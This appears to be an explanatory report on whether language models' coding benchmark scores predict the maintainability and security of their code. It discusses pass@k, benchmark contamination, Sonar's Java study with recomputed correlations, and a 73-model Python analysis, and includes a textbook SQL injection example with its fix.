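# Whether a Language Model's Coding Benchmark Score Predicts the Quality and Security of Its Code

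## What coding benchmarks measure, and what quality and security mean

A coding benchmark is a set of programming tasks on which researchers compare language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. The best-known ones score a model by how often its code passes tests of its intended behaviour. Developers use leaderboards of these scores to choose a model, but *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) notes that the leaderboards rarely take security into account. The people who take on the code have to read it, change it and protect it from attackers, sometimes for years. Studies so far conflict on whether models with higher scores write code that is easier to maintain and harder to attack. One study of Java code, by the software company Sonar, found no correlation.

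A small Python function shows how the two can part. It looks up a user by name in a database:

```python
def find_user(db, name):
    query = "SELECT id, name FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
    return db.execute(query).fetchall()
```

Suppose the task comes with two tests. One looks up "alice", who is in the table, and checks that the function returns her row. The other looks up "nobody" and checks for an empty list. The function passes both, but it inserts the name directly into a command in SQL, the language used to query the database, so a visitor can change the command by typing SQL in place of a name. This attack is called SQL injection. For example, if the visitor types `' OR '1'='1`, the condition becomes `name = '' OR '1'='1'`, which is true for every row, so the function returns the whole table. The fix is to send the name separately, so that the database treats it only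 as a value: `db.execute("SELECT id, name FROM users WHERE name = ?", (name,))`.

Both tests used ordinary names, and neither put a quotation mark in the input. (A customer called O'Brien would have crashed the function, so a more thorough functional test might have exposed the flaw by accident.)

### From prompt to score

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021) introduced HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 hand-written Python problems whose procedure is still standard. The model receives the opening line of a function, with its name and inputs, and a short description of what the function should do, then writes the rest. A program runs the completed function in a sandbox, an isolated environment where bad code can do no harm, against a set of hidden tests, 7.7 per problem on average. The function must pass every test, so one that fails a single test scores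 the same as one that does not run at all. Earlier work had often compared generated code with a reference answer, which lowers the score of a correct program that solves the problem differently.

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a working function on one try and a broken one on the next. Chen and colleagues therefore drew 200 samples per problem and reported pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples works. If a model writes n samples for a task and c of them pass, then

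pass@k = average over all tasks of [ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) ]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the probability that k samples, drawn at random from the n, are all failures. Subtracting it from 1 leaves the probability that at least one of them works. When k is 1, the fraction becomes (n − c)/n and the whole bracket shrinks to c/n, the share of samples that pass.

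If a model generates five samples for each of three tasks, and two samples pass on the first task, none on the second and all five on the third, then pass@1 is the average of 0.4, 0 and 1, or about 0.47. For pass@2, the first task's five samples form ten possible pairs. Three of these contain only failures, so the task contributes 1 − 3/10 = 0.7, and the average rises to about 0.57. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − 0.4)² would give 0.64 for the first task, but Chen and colleagues showed that this formula is biased.

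The choice of k greatly affects the score. Chen and colleagues reported that Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. The larger figure is relevant only to a user who already has tests good enough to pick out a working sample. Comparisons between models usually report pass@1. When each model gets one attempt per task, pass@1 is the share of tasks solved, or the functional pass rate.

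### The well-known benchmarks, and which of them still count

*Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) introduced MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems) in the same summer as HumanEval. It has 974 tasks that an entry-level programmer could solve, with reference solutions of about seven lines. Each task has three tests that the code must pass, and the prompt includes them.

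LiveCodeBench tests whether a model can solve programming-contest problems. Jain, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LiveCodeBench*, recorded the date of each contest so that they could test a model only on problems newer than its training data. They were worried about contamination, where a model may be remembering an answer it saw in training. The worry was justified, since a DeepSeek model did considerably worse on problems from after its release, as did GPT-4o on problems from after its training cutoff.

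*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tests models on whole projects rather than single functions. It contains 2,294 issues (bug reports and feature requests) from 12 popular Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. The model receives the text of an issue and the project's entire code, and must produce a patch, a set of edits that resolves the issue. At least one test must go from failing to passing, and a median of 51 others check whether the patch broke anything that worked before.

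HumanEval and MBPP are now too easy to separate strong models. Sharifloo, Heydari and colleagues (2025) found in *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* that Claude Sonnet 4 failed only 2 of HumanEval's 164 tasks and 11 of 378 from MBPP, compared with 54 of 175 recent problems in LiveCodeBench. Scores on SWE-bench have also risen close to the maximum, though more slowly. The best model of 2023 resolved 1.96% of its issues. According to a table in R&D World (2026), by June 2026 Claude Fable 5 had scored 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that engineers had checked by hand.

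By then OpenAI had given up on Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported that every leading model it probed could reproduce some of the original fixes or task details from memory. It also reported an audit of 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models kept failing, 59.4% of which had serious faults in the tests or the description. One test imported a function by a name that appeared nowhere in the task, so a correct fix with a differently named function failed. OpenAI recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of Pro's tasks were broken. The faults included thin test coverage, which lets an incomplete fix pass and which human reviewers judged to be the most common problem in 9.4% of the benchmark.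 So a pass is an imperfect measure even of whether the code works.

As of late 2026, none of the four in its original form determines how the leading models rank. Artificial Analysis builds the index in its *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* from FrontierCode, Terminal-Bench 4.1 and SWE-Atlas. OpenAI's coding figures for GPT-6 Astra, as InfoQ (2026) reported them, came from Terminal-Bench 4.0 and DeepSWE. SWE-bench is still used in its Pro version. LLM Reference, a site that tracks scores, lists 93.0% on Pro for Claude Fable 5.2, taken from the document that Anthropic published with the model in November. Researchers also still use the older benchmarks to study code quality, because that work needs many programs with known test results.

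A functional score means little without the name of its benchmark. In the R&D World table, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.6% on SWE-bench Verified and 69.2% on SWE-bench Pro. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reports a score of 13.4% for the same model on the hardest tier of FrontierCode.

### Maintainability, reliability and security

*Beyond Functional Correctness* (Huang, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three properties that a pass rate leaves out. Maintainability is how easily people can understand, modify and extend the code. Reliability is how likely the code is to run without failing under expected conditions; a program that forgets to close its files may pass every test and still fail on its thousandth request. Security concerns vulnerabilities, the flaws that an attacker could exploit to read or alter data or disable the system. The international standard ISO/IEC 25010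 counts security as one of several attributes of software quality, and *Toward Functional and Non-Functional Evaluation of Application-Level Code Generation* (2026) follows it. In everyday use, "code quality" mostly means maintainability and reliability, and people treat security separately. The function `find_user` shows why, since it is short, readable and easy to change but vulnerable to attack.

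Researchers mostly measure these properties by static analysis, checking source code against a list of rules without running it. Each violation is called a finding, and it may point to a bug, a vulnerability or a code smell. A code smell is a pattern, such as duplicated code, that does no harm when the program runs but makes the code harder to understand or change. Huang and colleagues used three common tools for Python. Pylint reports breaches of style, needlessly complicated structure and probable mistakes. Radon measures size and structure. Its metrics include cyclomatic complexity, which rises with every branch and loop, and a Maintainability Index, which combines several such metrics into one number. SonarQube sorts its findings into maintainability, reliability and security.

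Static analysis takes little effort to run, gives consistent results, and works on programs without tests, but it is a rough proxy. The Maintainability Index, for example, does not measure whether the names make sense or the design is clear. Program length also distorts counts of findings. A 40-line program with two findings looks cleaner than a 200-line program with five, but it has 50 findings per thousand lines, while the longer program has 25. Finding density, which is the number of findings divided by the amount of code, can therefore rank two models in the opposite order from the raw count.

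For security, the greater danger is that the rules miss weaknesses. A rule against assembling SQL commands from pieces of text would catch `find_user`, but insecure code that matches no rule goes unreported. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite a case in which the analysis tool CodeQL found the weakness researchers were looking for in 18.46% of code samples from the assistant GitHub Copilot, while people reading the same code found it in 73.84%. The rules also produce false alarms. The alternative is to run the program on an attacker's input and see what happens. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review, lists several newer benchmarks that combine security tests with functional ones.

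Both approaches describe flaws using the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue maintained by the non-profit MITRE that gives each type of weakness a number. For example, CWE-89 is SQL injection. CWE-117 is log injection, where an attacker forges entries in a program's log by inserting line breaks. CWE-125 is reading past the end of a block of memory, a typical mistake in C. The numbers don't indicate how severe a particular instance is, so a count of CWEs in a model's code can give a trivial flaw the same weight as a disastrous one.

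### What it would mean for a score to predict quality

Three people might ask whether a benchmark score "predicts" quality, and they could get different answers from the same data. Someone choosing between models wants to know whether the ones with higher functional scores also write cleaner and safer code. Someone deciding on an upgrade wants to know only whether a model's successor improves on both counts. A developer who already uses one model, and keeps only the programs that pass the tests, wants to know whether those programs are cleaner than the ones that fail.

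The usual statistic for the comparison across models is the correlation coefficient, r. Each model has two scores, x and y. For each score, take the model's distance from the average of all the models; then

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[ Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)² ]

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages and Σ means adding up over the models. The result lies between −1 and 1. It is positive when models that are above average on one score tend to be above average on the other, negative when they tend to be below it, and near 0 when there is no straight-line relation.

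Imagine two companies, A and B, each with an old model and a new one:

| Model | Functional pass rate | Programs without a vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| A, old | 60% | 50% |
| A, new | 70% | 60% |
| B, old | 80% | 40% |
| B, new | 90% | 50% |

Each company's new model scores ten points higher than its old one on both measures. Across the four models, though, r is −0.32, because company B's models write code that works more often but is less secure. A buyer who went by the functional score alone would pick B's new model and get more vulnerable code than A's new model writes. Research can likewise find, without contradiction, that models improve on both measures within each family and that the two are only weakly correlated across models. In each of the seven model families that Santos de Moura and colleagues followed over three releases, the newest release wrote more code that was both working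 and secure than the oldest. *HardSecBench* (2026), which tests models on code for designing hardware, found only a weak correlation across models between security and general coding ability.

The correlation coefficient doesn't reflect how high the scores are. If the last column of the table read 10, 11, 12 and 13%, r would be 1, but every model would still be dangerous. With only four models, a value of −0.32 could easily be due to chance. When the leading models all score within a few points of one another, as they now do on HumanEval, small accidents in the tests can determine their order, and a weak correlation may be due more to the benchmark than to the models.

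None of this shows whether one model's passing programs are cleaner than its failing ones. Suppose model A passes 60 tasks out of 100, averaging one finding per passing program and two per failing program. Model B passes 90, averaging two findings per passing program and three per failing program. For both models, passing the tests goes with cleaner code. Yet A averages 1.4 findings per program overall and B averages 2.1, so the model with the higher score writes the messier code. The comparison within a model is also easy to get wrong, because harder tasks call for longer programs and cause more failures. Huang and colleagues also warn that a failed program may look short and simple only because part of the solution is missing.

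## Sonar's Java study and its finding of no correlation

The claim that benchmark scores and code quality are unrelated comes from Sonar, the Swiss company that makes SonarQube. In *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code*, Sabra, Schmitt and Tyler (2025) gave 4,442 Java tasks to five models and ran SonarQube on all the code they wrote. They concluded that there was "no correlation between a model's functional performance and the quality of its code". Their own table contradicts this. Functional performance correlates strongly with both the number of SonarQube findings per task and the number per line, but in opposite directions.

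### How Sonar ran the study

The five models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet; OpenAI's GPT-4o; Meta's Llama 3.2 90B; and OpenCoder-8B, a small open-source model. Each received the same prompts, which asked for Java code that would compile. To minimize randomness, Sabra and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which makes a model always choose its most likely next word. SonarQube then checked every file against its roughly 550 default Java rules.

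The 4,442 tasks came from three collections. Two are Java versions of HumanEval and MBPP, which have tests. The third, ComplexCodeEval, takes its tasks from real open-source projects, and Sonar ran no tests on it. Sonar's *The Coding Personalities of Leading LLMs* (2025), a company report published a few weeks earlier on the same data, lists 158 HumanEval tasks and 385 MBPP tasks. The pass rate therefore covers 543 tasks, or 12% of the total, while the findings come from all of them.

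This mismatch doesn't invalidate the comparison, because a buyer who looks up a HumanEval score also wants to know about code for other, more realistic work. But nobody knows whether the code worked for 88% of the tasks, so the study can't show whether working code is cleaner than broken code.

| Model | Functional pass rate | Lines of code | Findings | Findings per KLOC | "Findings per passing task" |
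|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77.04% | 370,816 | 7,225 | 19.48 | 2.11 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.46% | 288,126 | 6,576 | 22.82 | 2.04 |
| GPT-4o | 69.67% | 209,994 | 5,476 | 26.08 | 1.77 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 61.47% | 196,927 | 5,159 | 26.20 | 1.89 |
| OpenCoder-8B | 60.43% | 120,288 | 3,903 | 32.45 | 1.45 |

Some of the gaps in the first column are small. Llama led OpenCoder by about six tasks out of 543, but OpenCoder scored higher on HumanEval alone, with 64.36% to Llama's 61.64%.

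Between 90% and 93% of each model's findings were code smells, so the total is mostly a count of smells:

| Model | Code smells | Bugs | Vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per KLOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6,661 | 423 | 141 | 0.38 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6,108 | 352 | 116 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o | 4,958 | 406 | 112 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 4,638 | 398 | 123 | 0.62 |
| OpenCoder-8B | 3,589 | 247 | 67 | 0.56 |

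Many of the smells are trivial. For example, 661 of OpenCoder's 3,589 smells are empty classes. A model that has to produce a compilable file for a method from someone else's project may well invent empty classes to stand in for the missing parts, so these smells may reflect the test set-up as much as the model. The vulnerabilities are few but mostly serious. SonarQube rated between 56% and 71% of each model's vulnerabilities "blocker", its highest severity. All five models wrote passwords directly into the source code, where anyone with access to the code can read them. For every model but OpenCoder, the largest group of vulnerabilities was injection and path traversal, an attack in which a visitor supplies a file name that leads outside the intended folder.

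### The correlations in the published table

Sabra and colleagues argue that there is no correlation by pointing out that OpenCoder had the lowest pass rate and the fewest findings per passing task, while Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest pass rate and the most findings. However, this pattern is what a positive correlation would look like. They do not report a correlation coefficient, so the values of r below were calculated for this report from Sonar's published figures.

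Take the pass rate and the total number of findings. The average pass rate is 68.21% and the average number of findings is 5,667.8. For each model, subtract the average from both figures and multiply the two differences:

| Model | Pass rate minus average | Findings minus average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.83 | 1,557.2 | 13,744 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.25 | 908.2 | 3,856 |
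| GPT-4o | 1.46 | −191.8 | −279 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | −6.74 | −508.8 | 3,431 |
| OpenCoder-8B | −7.78 | −1,764.8 | 13,737 |

The products add up to 34,489. The squared differences add up to 204.12 for the pass rates and 6,659,883 for the findings. Then

r = 34,489 / √(204.12 × 6,659,883) = 34,489 / 36,870 ≈ 0.94

The same calculation with the other columns gives:

| Compared with the functional pass rate | r |
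|---|---|
| Total findings | +0.94 |
| Findings per passing task | +0.78 |
| Total vulnerabilities | +0.70 |
| Findings per KLOC | −0.89 |
| Vulnerabilities per KLOC | −0.91 |

In the first table, total findings fall and findings per KLOC rise with each step down in pass rate.

The sign flips because the stronger models wrote much more code. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 3.08 times as many lines as OpenCoder for the same tasks, and each line had only 0.60 times as many findings. Multiplying the two gives 1.85 times as many findings overall. Across the five models, the correlation between pass rate and lines of code is +0.93. (Comments don't explain this, since Sonar counts comment lines separately.)

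So "no correlation" is the wrong description. Sabra and colleagues also write that a functional score is not a good indicator of overall quality. That claim is better supported if it means that a buyer can't assume a higher score brings fewer problems, since by one reasonable count the higher-scoring models had more.

Complexity is an exception, because its correlation with the pass rate is positive both in total (+0.95) and per line (+0.74). SonarQube's cognitive complexity estimates how hard code is for a person to follow, giving extra weight to nested conditions and loops. Sonar's *3 LLM coding flaws all leaders need to know* (2025), an executive summary from October, reports a "clear correlation" between benchmark score and complexity, and calls it a performance tax. Sonar therefore concluded from largely the same data, within about two months, both that scores are unrelated to quality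 and that high-scoring models write code that is harder to maintain.

### Dividing by tasks, by lines or by working solutions

For a team that has fifty features to build and must review all the code, the number of findings per task is the useful measure, because the features are fixed but the amount of code depends on the model. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.63 findings per task and OpenCoder 0.88. The same reasoning applies to security, because an attacker can exploit a vulnerability however much harmless code surrounds it. If a model writes twice as much code with half the vulnerability density, the application has the same number of vulnerabilities and is no safer.

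Finding density instead measures how clean a given amount of code is. It is useful for comparing a model's code with an existing codebase, or for comparing two models that write about the same amount. It can also be fairer to a model whose extra lines do something worthwhile, such as checking inputs or handling errors. But if a model padded every file with a hundred pointless but tidy lines, its finding density would fall even though its code would be worse.

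The study's "findings per passing task" is all of a model's findings divided by an estimate of how many tasks it passed. For Claude Sonnet 4, the pass rate times the number of tasks is 0.7704 × 4,442, or about 3,422. Dividing all 7,225 findings by 3,422 gives 2.11, the published figure, and the other models' figures come out the same way. The paper's abstract says that the study measured findings in solutions that passed the functional tests, but the 7,225 findings include those in solutions that failed and in the 3,899 tasks without tests. So a team that discards failing solutions can't use this figure to learn how many findings each working solution has. The estimate of 3,422 passing tasks also assumes that the model would do as well on code from real projects as on HumanEval and MBPP.

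The resulting number is hard to interpret. A model could score badly even if all its findings were in solutions that failed. The pass rate is also in the denominator, so a higher pass rate lowers the figure even when the number of findings is the same. This is why the correlation drops from +0.94 for total findings to +0.78 for this figure. To get the number the abstract describes, Sonar would have to count findings only in the HumanEval and MBPP solutions that passed.

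### How little five models can show

With only five models, chance alone can produce a large r. Unrelated scores would give an r beyond about ±0.88, the usual 5% threshold, one time in twenty. The values +0.94, −0.89 and −0.91 are beyond this threshold, the last two narrowly, while +0.78 and +0.70 are not. Even for the values that pass, the size of the relation is very uncertain. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.3 to 0.996 for +0.94, and −0.99 to −0.04 for findings per KLOC.

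Those calculations also assume the five models were drawn independently from a larger population, but Sonar picked them by hand, two come from the same company, and the paper describes OpenCoder as having a Llama architecture.

In a follow-up, Sonar tested a sixth model, GPT-5, at its minimal reasoning setting, which allows little or no reasoning before it answers. GPT-5 passed 75.37% of the tests, second only to Claude Sonnet 4, but wrote 490,010 lines with 13,057 findings, far more than any of the others. Adding it to the table weakens the correlations too much to base a purchase on them. The correlation with findings per KLOC changes from −0.89 to −0.76, which misses the significance threshold for six models (about 0.81). For total findings, r falls from +0.94 to +0.69. For total vulnerabilities, it falls from +0.70 to +0.21, because GPT-5 produced only 60 vulnerabilities, fewer than even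 OpenCoder.

GPT-5's results also show why overall finding density is a poor guide to security. GPT-5 had more findings per KLOC (26.65) than every model in the original study except OpenCoder, but by far the lowest vulnerability density of the six, at 0.12 per KLOC. In a later Sonar article, *How to choose your LLM without ruining your Java code*, Vila Lopez advises developers to assume that there are vulnerabilities when a model's overall density exceeds 25. That assumption is prudent with any model, but the rule would make GPT-5 look more dangerous than Claude Sonnet 4, which had three times as many vulnerabilities per line.

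Sonar's *How reasoning impacts LLM coding models* (2025) then compared GPT-5 with itself at four reasoning settings, which removes the differences between companies and training methods:

| GPT-5 reasoning setting | Functional pass rate | Lines of code | Findings | Findings per KLOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 75.37% | 490,010 | 13,057 | 26.65 |
| Low | 80.50% | 561,325 | 13,887 | 24.74 |
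| Medium | 81.96% | 611,112 | 16,629 | 27.21 |
| High | 81.78% | 727,154 | 19,968 | 27.46 |

From the minimal to the high setting, the pass rate rose by 6.4 points and total findings rose by 53%, while the density of findings hardly changed. Moving from medium to high seems not to have been worthwhile on these tasks, since it added 3,339 findings, didn't improve the pass rate, and raised the cost of running the benchmark from $64 to $189. But the pass rate on HumanEval was 96.84% at both settings, which left little room for improvement, and harder tasks might have shown some benefit.

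### From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4

Sabra and colleagues also examined the effect of upgrading by comparing one model with its successor. Claude Sonnet 4's test pass rate was 4.6 percentage points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, and it wrote 29% more code. Blocker bugs, the most severe kind, rose from 7.10% to 13.71% of all bugs.

The percentages correspond to 25 blocker bugs for the older model and 58 for the newer one, or about 87 and 156 per million lines of code. The share of blocker bugs therefore rose because they became more common, not merely because there were fewer minor bugs. This happened even though the density of all bugs fell slightly, from 1.22 to 1.14 per KLOC.

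Nearly all of these blockers are resource leaks, in which a program fails to close files or network connections after use. Sonar classes such leaks as blockers and found 54 of them in Claude Sonnet 4's code. The older model had only 25 blocker bugs of all kinds, so at least 29 of the 33 additional ones must be leaks. Functional tests seldom reveal this kind of error, but a team can look for it and correct it. The increase is therefore a specific problem and not a sign that the newer model's code had become worse in general.

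The evidence of decline is much weaker for vulnerabilities. The blocker share rose from 56.03% to 59.57%, with 65 blocker vulnerabilities in the older model's code and 84 in the newer model's, but both models produced about 226 per million lines. Sonar's company report stated that the newer model's bugs and vulnerabilities were almost twice as likely to be blockers, but this is true only of the bugs.

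### What Sonar found in newer models

All five of the original models are now old. Sonar has since turned the study into a public leaderboard, and Sarkar (2026) said in a conference talk, *Can LLMs generate Enterprise Quality Code?*, that more than 53 models and settings had been evaluated. The method's main weakness remains, because the pass rate still comes only from HumanEval and MBPP, according to Sonar's *Evaluation Pipeline*. About 3,900 ComplexCodeEval tasks count only towards the quality measures.

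Sonar's articles have enough detail to compare seven newer models. The last column is density multiplied by lines of code, rounded to the nearest hundred.

| Model | Functional pass rate | Lines of code | Findings per KLOC | Total findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 88.6% | 916,813 | 20.52 | 18,800 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.62% | 639,465 | 15.15 | 9,700 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 82.9% | 391,456 | 17.74 | 6,900 |
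| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.52% | 336,283 | 24.10 | 8,100 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.99% | 750,198 | 18.52 | 13,900 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 79.96% | 617,132 | 24.27 | 15,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.66% | 702,720 | 17.62 | 12,400 |

Neither of the original correlations holds across these seven models. For total findings, r is about +0.34, and for findings per KLOC it is about −0.06, both far below the 0.75 needed for statistical significance with seven models. These results are closer to "no correlation" than anything in the 2025 paper, but they aren't strong evidence for it. The seven are just the models with published figures, they come from two companies, and most of their pass rates are within a few points of one another.

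Small differences in pass rate between models may not be stable. Sonar's *The intelligence paradox* reported a pass rate of 82.38% for Claude Opus 4.6 and treated the drop from Opus 4.5's 83.62% as a decline. Later Sonar articles reported 82.55% and then 82.72% for the same model. Opus 4.7's pass rate rose from 82.52% to 83.66% when Sonar refreshed the leaderboard, a difference of about six tasks. That change is larger than the gap between many neighbouring models.

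The length of the code has continued to vary hugely between models. In *New data on code quality*, Sarkar reported similar pass rates for Gemini 3 Pro (81.72%) and GPT-5.2 High (80.66%), but Gemini wrote about 289,000 lines for the tasks and GPT-5.2 wrote 974,379. Sarkar judged GPT-5.2 to have the best security of the five models compared, with 16 blocker vulnerabilities per million lines against Gemini's 66. That fourfold advantage nearly disappears over the whole set of tasks because GPT-5.2 wrote so much more code, which brings the totals to about 16 vulnerabilities for GPT-5.2 and 19 for Gemini.

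Vulnerability density can rise when a model writes more concise code, even if the number of vulnerabilities barely changes. Sarkar found in *Claude Opus 4.7* that this model wrote 40% less code than Opus 4.6 with practically the same pass rate. Vulnerabilities in the two highest severity classes rose from 109 to 193 per million lines, which Sarkar described as a regression, but their total number rose only from about 62 to 65. Blockers, one of the two classes, rose from about 30 to 38, so there was some deterioration, but most of the increase in density comes from the smaller amount of code.

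Other changes look the same whether one counts vulnerabilities per line or in total. Carlsen-Phelan and Sarkar, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra*, compared the Sol version of GPT-5.6 with GPT-5.5. The pass rate rose by 3.3 points, but vulnerability density nearly tripled, from 68 to 197 per million lines. Sol wrote only 7% more code, so the total number of vulnerabilities also tripled, from about 48 to 148. But the number of vulnerabilities at the highest severity level halved, and most of the increase was at the level below.

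Claude Opus 5 is the hardest case to judge. Sonar (2026) reported that its pass rate was 5.7 points higher than that of Opus 4.8, after three releases that had barely differed. Bug density fell by 14% and vulnerability density by 20%. But Opus 5 wrote 2.3 times as much code, so bugs rose from 263 to 528 and vulnerabilities from 123 to 230. Code smells increased both per line and in total. Findings about Java collections and generics, the features that declare what type of item a list may hold, more than doubled per line and made up nearly half of all smells. Without that category, smell density would have fallen by about 16% instead of rising by 17%.

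In its later article on Opus 5, Sonar itself explains that density and total counts measure different things, and warns that if the extra code is unnecessary, "dividing by it flatters the result". This is a considerable improvement on the 2025 paper. But to decide whether the extra code was necessary, someone would have to read it, or at least test what it does, and Sonar's method includes neither step.

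Sonar also has a commercial interest in the results. Its *LLM leaderboard for code quality, complexity & security* describes the evaluation as independent, but the same page offers to license the company's training and benchmark data. Sonar also measures the code with SonarQube, its own product, and then recommends SonarQube as the remedy. This doesn't make the figures wrong, and Sonar deserves credit for publishing enough of them to test its conclusions. But it has given the same advice whatever the data showed. When Opus 4.7 wrote less code, Sonar argued that the denser code needed closer review, and when Opus 5 wrote more, it argued that the greater volume needed automated checking. Both points are sensible, but neither depends on whether a benchmark score predicts quality. Answering that question reliably requires many more models than Sonar's first paper had, and the larger Python study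 by Huang and colleagues has that advantage.

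## Maintainability across 73 models and in reviewers' judgement

Huang and colleagues compared 73 models, up from five in Sonar's first paper, and knew whether each program had passed its tests. They took the programs from LiveCodeBench's public archive of submissions, which covers up to 1,055 contest problems, and kept the first of each model's ten attempts at a problem. They checked the resulting 65,663 Python programs with Pylint, Radon and SonarQube.

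Models that solve more problems tend to write longer and more complex code, with more comments and style findings but fewer errors. However, among individual programs, those that pass the tests have a higher average Maintainability Index and fewer SonarQube maintainability findings than those that fail.

### Complexity and the Maintainability Index

Cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through code. It starts at 1 and rises by 1 at each point where the program can go two ways, such as an `if` or a loop. `find_user` has a complexity of 1. If it also returned an empty list for a blank name and looped over several databases, its complexity would be 3. Higher complexity means more paths to follow and test, but it isn't necessarily a fault, because a hard problem may need many branches.

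The Maintainability Index runs from 0 to 100, and higher is better. Radon's documentation gives it as

MI = max( 0, 100 × [ 171 − 5.2 ln V − 0.23 G − 16.2 ln L + 50 sin √(2.4 C) ] / 171 )

where G is the cyclomatic complexity, L is the number of lines of code, and C is the percentage of comment lines, converted to radians. V is the Halstead volume, which grows with the number of operators and operands in the code (symbols such as `+` and names such as `query`) and with how many different ones there are.

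With these weights, a model can raise the index far more by commenting its code than by simplifying it, even if the comments are useless. Going from no comments to 20 comment lines per 100 raises the index by 23 points. Ten extra branches lower it by just over 1 point, and doubling the number of lines lowers it by about 7, not counting the effect on V.

This affects how the models compare. Huang and colleagues published detailed figures for ten models, the best from each of ten organisations. The table shows five of them, averaged over the hard problems that each model solved:

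| Model | Lines of code | Comment lines | Complexity | Maintainability Index | SonarQube maintainability findings per 100 lines | Pylint findings per 100 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (Thinking) | 27.28 | 6.41 | 7.10 | 75.96 | 3.13 | 45.31 |
| o3 (High) | 35.90 | 11.68 | 13.45 | 60.50 | 5.91 | 27.04 |
| Qwen3-235B | 41.05 | 3.87 | 14.50 | 54.81 | 5.80 | 33.78 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 42.08 | 0.03 | 15.50 | 40.70 | 4.40 | 31.84 |
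| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | 46.68 | 0.00 | 18.06 | 39.71 | 4.68 | 127.28 |

Three of the ten models write almost no comments, and they have the three lowest indexes. DeepSeek's solutions are only six lines longer than o3's and slightly more complex, but their index is 20 points lower. Yet DeepSeek's code is cleaner than o3's by SonarQube's count. Claude Opus 4 does best on the index and on SonarQube, but it has the second-most Pylint findings per line, after Nemotron. So which model looks most maintainable depends partly on the tool. The averages also cover different problems because each model solved a different set. If a model failed the hardest problems, its average leaves out the long programs they require.

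### What remains after removing failures and dividing by length

A failed program may be short just because it is unfinished, so Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison using only correct programs. The models' code still differed in length, complexity and maintainability. Unfinished programs therefore don't explain all the differences.

Dividing the number of findings by program length makes a bigger difference. Qwen3-235B's correct solutions have 5.19 Pylint findings per program on easy problems and 13.87 on hard ones. The hard solutions are 3.6 times as long, at 41.05 lines compared with 11.36, so the density falls from 45.68 to 33.78 findings per 100 lines. Most of the findings concern style, and some style rules apply once per file or function, such as the rule that each should begin with a description. Such findings add more to the density of a short program. SonarQube's maintainability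 findings rise from 0.63 to 2.38 per program, but their density barely changes, from 5.55 to 5.80 per 100 lines.

As with Sonar's Java data, several differences between models shrink or reverse after the division. Huang and colleagues describe these patterns without giving correlation coefficients, so their study doesn't establish how closely score and code length correlate across the 73 models.

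Passing programs are longer on average than failing ones when all models and difficulty levels are combined, but not within most of the ten models with published details. On hard problems, eight of the ten wrote shorter code when they succeeded than they did overall. The combined average is probably longer for passing programs because stronger models write longer code and produce more of the programs that pass.

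A developer who already uses one model and keeps only the solutions that pass may get slightly more maintainable code. Qwen's solutions to hard problems average 2.65 SonarQube maintainability findings, and the correct ones average 2.38. Most of this difference is because the correct solutions are shorter, as the rates per 100 lines are 6.04 and 5.80. DeepSeek's average falls further, from 2.34 to 1.85, and some of that drop remains after adjusting for length.

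The complexity figures can't be checked in the same way, because Huang and colleagues evidently calculated them differently in the two tables. For Kimi-k1.6, another of the ten models, average complexity on easy problems is 8.94 in the table of all programs and 4.02 in the table of correct ones, although the length and the number of Pylint findings are almost identical.

### Why HumanEval gives a different answer

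Huang and colleagues repeated the analysis on HumanEval with the 29 models they could still run. There, higher-scoring models tended to write code with fewer Pylint findings, a higher Maintainability Index and fewer SonarQube maintainability findings. Their tendency to write much longer code was weaker than in the original analysis.

The tasks probably explain most of this. A HumanEval problem usually needs only a few lines, so a correct solution needn't be longer than a wrong one, and the number of findings depends mainly on how carefully the model writes. A hard contest problem may need an elaborate algorithm that a weaker model never attempts, so a correct solution can have more branches and lines for the tools to flag. The 29 models are also a different selection from the 73, which may have contributed. Either way, anyone who reads that "better models write cleaner code" needs to know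 which benchmark the claim is based on.

Neither benchmark can show whether a model writes secure code. SonarQube's average number of security findings rounds to zero for all ten models at every difficulty level, and there were none on HumanEval. Contest programs read input and print an answer. They rarely open files, run shell commands, check passwords or query a database, so a flaw like the one in `find_user` has almost no chance to occur.

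### Improving one quality at the expense of another

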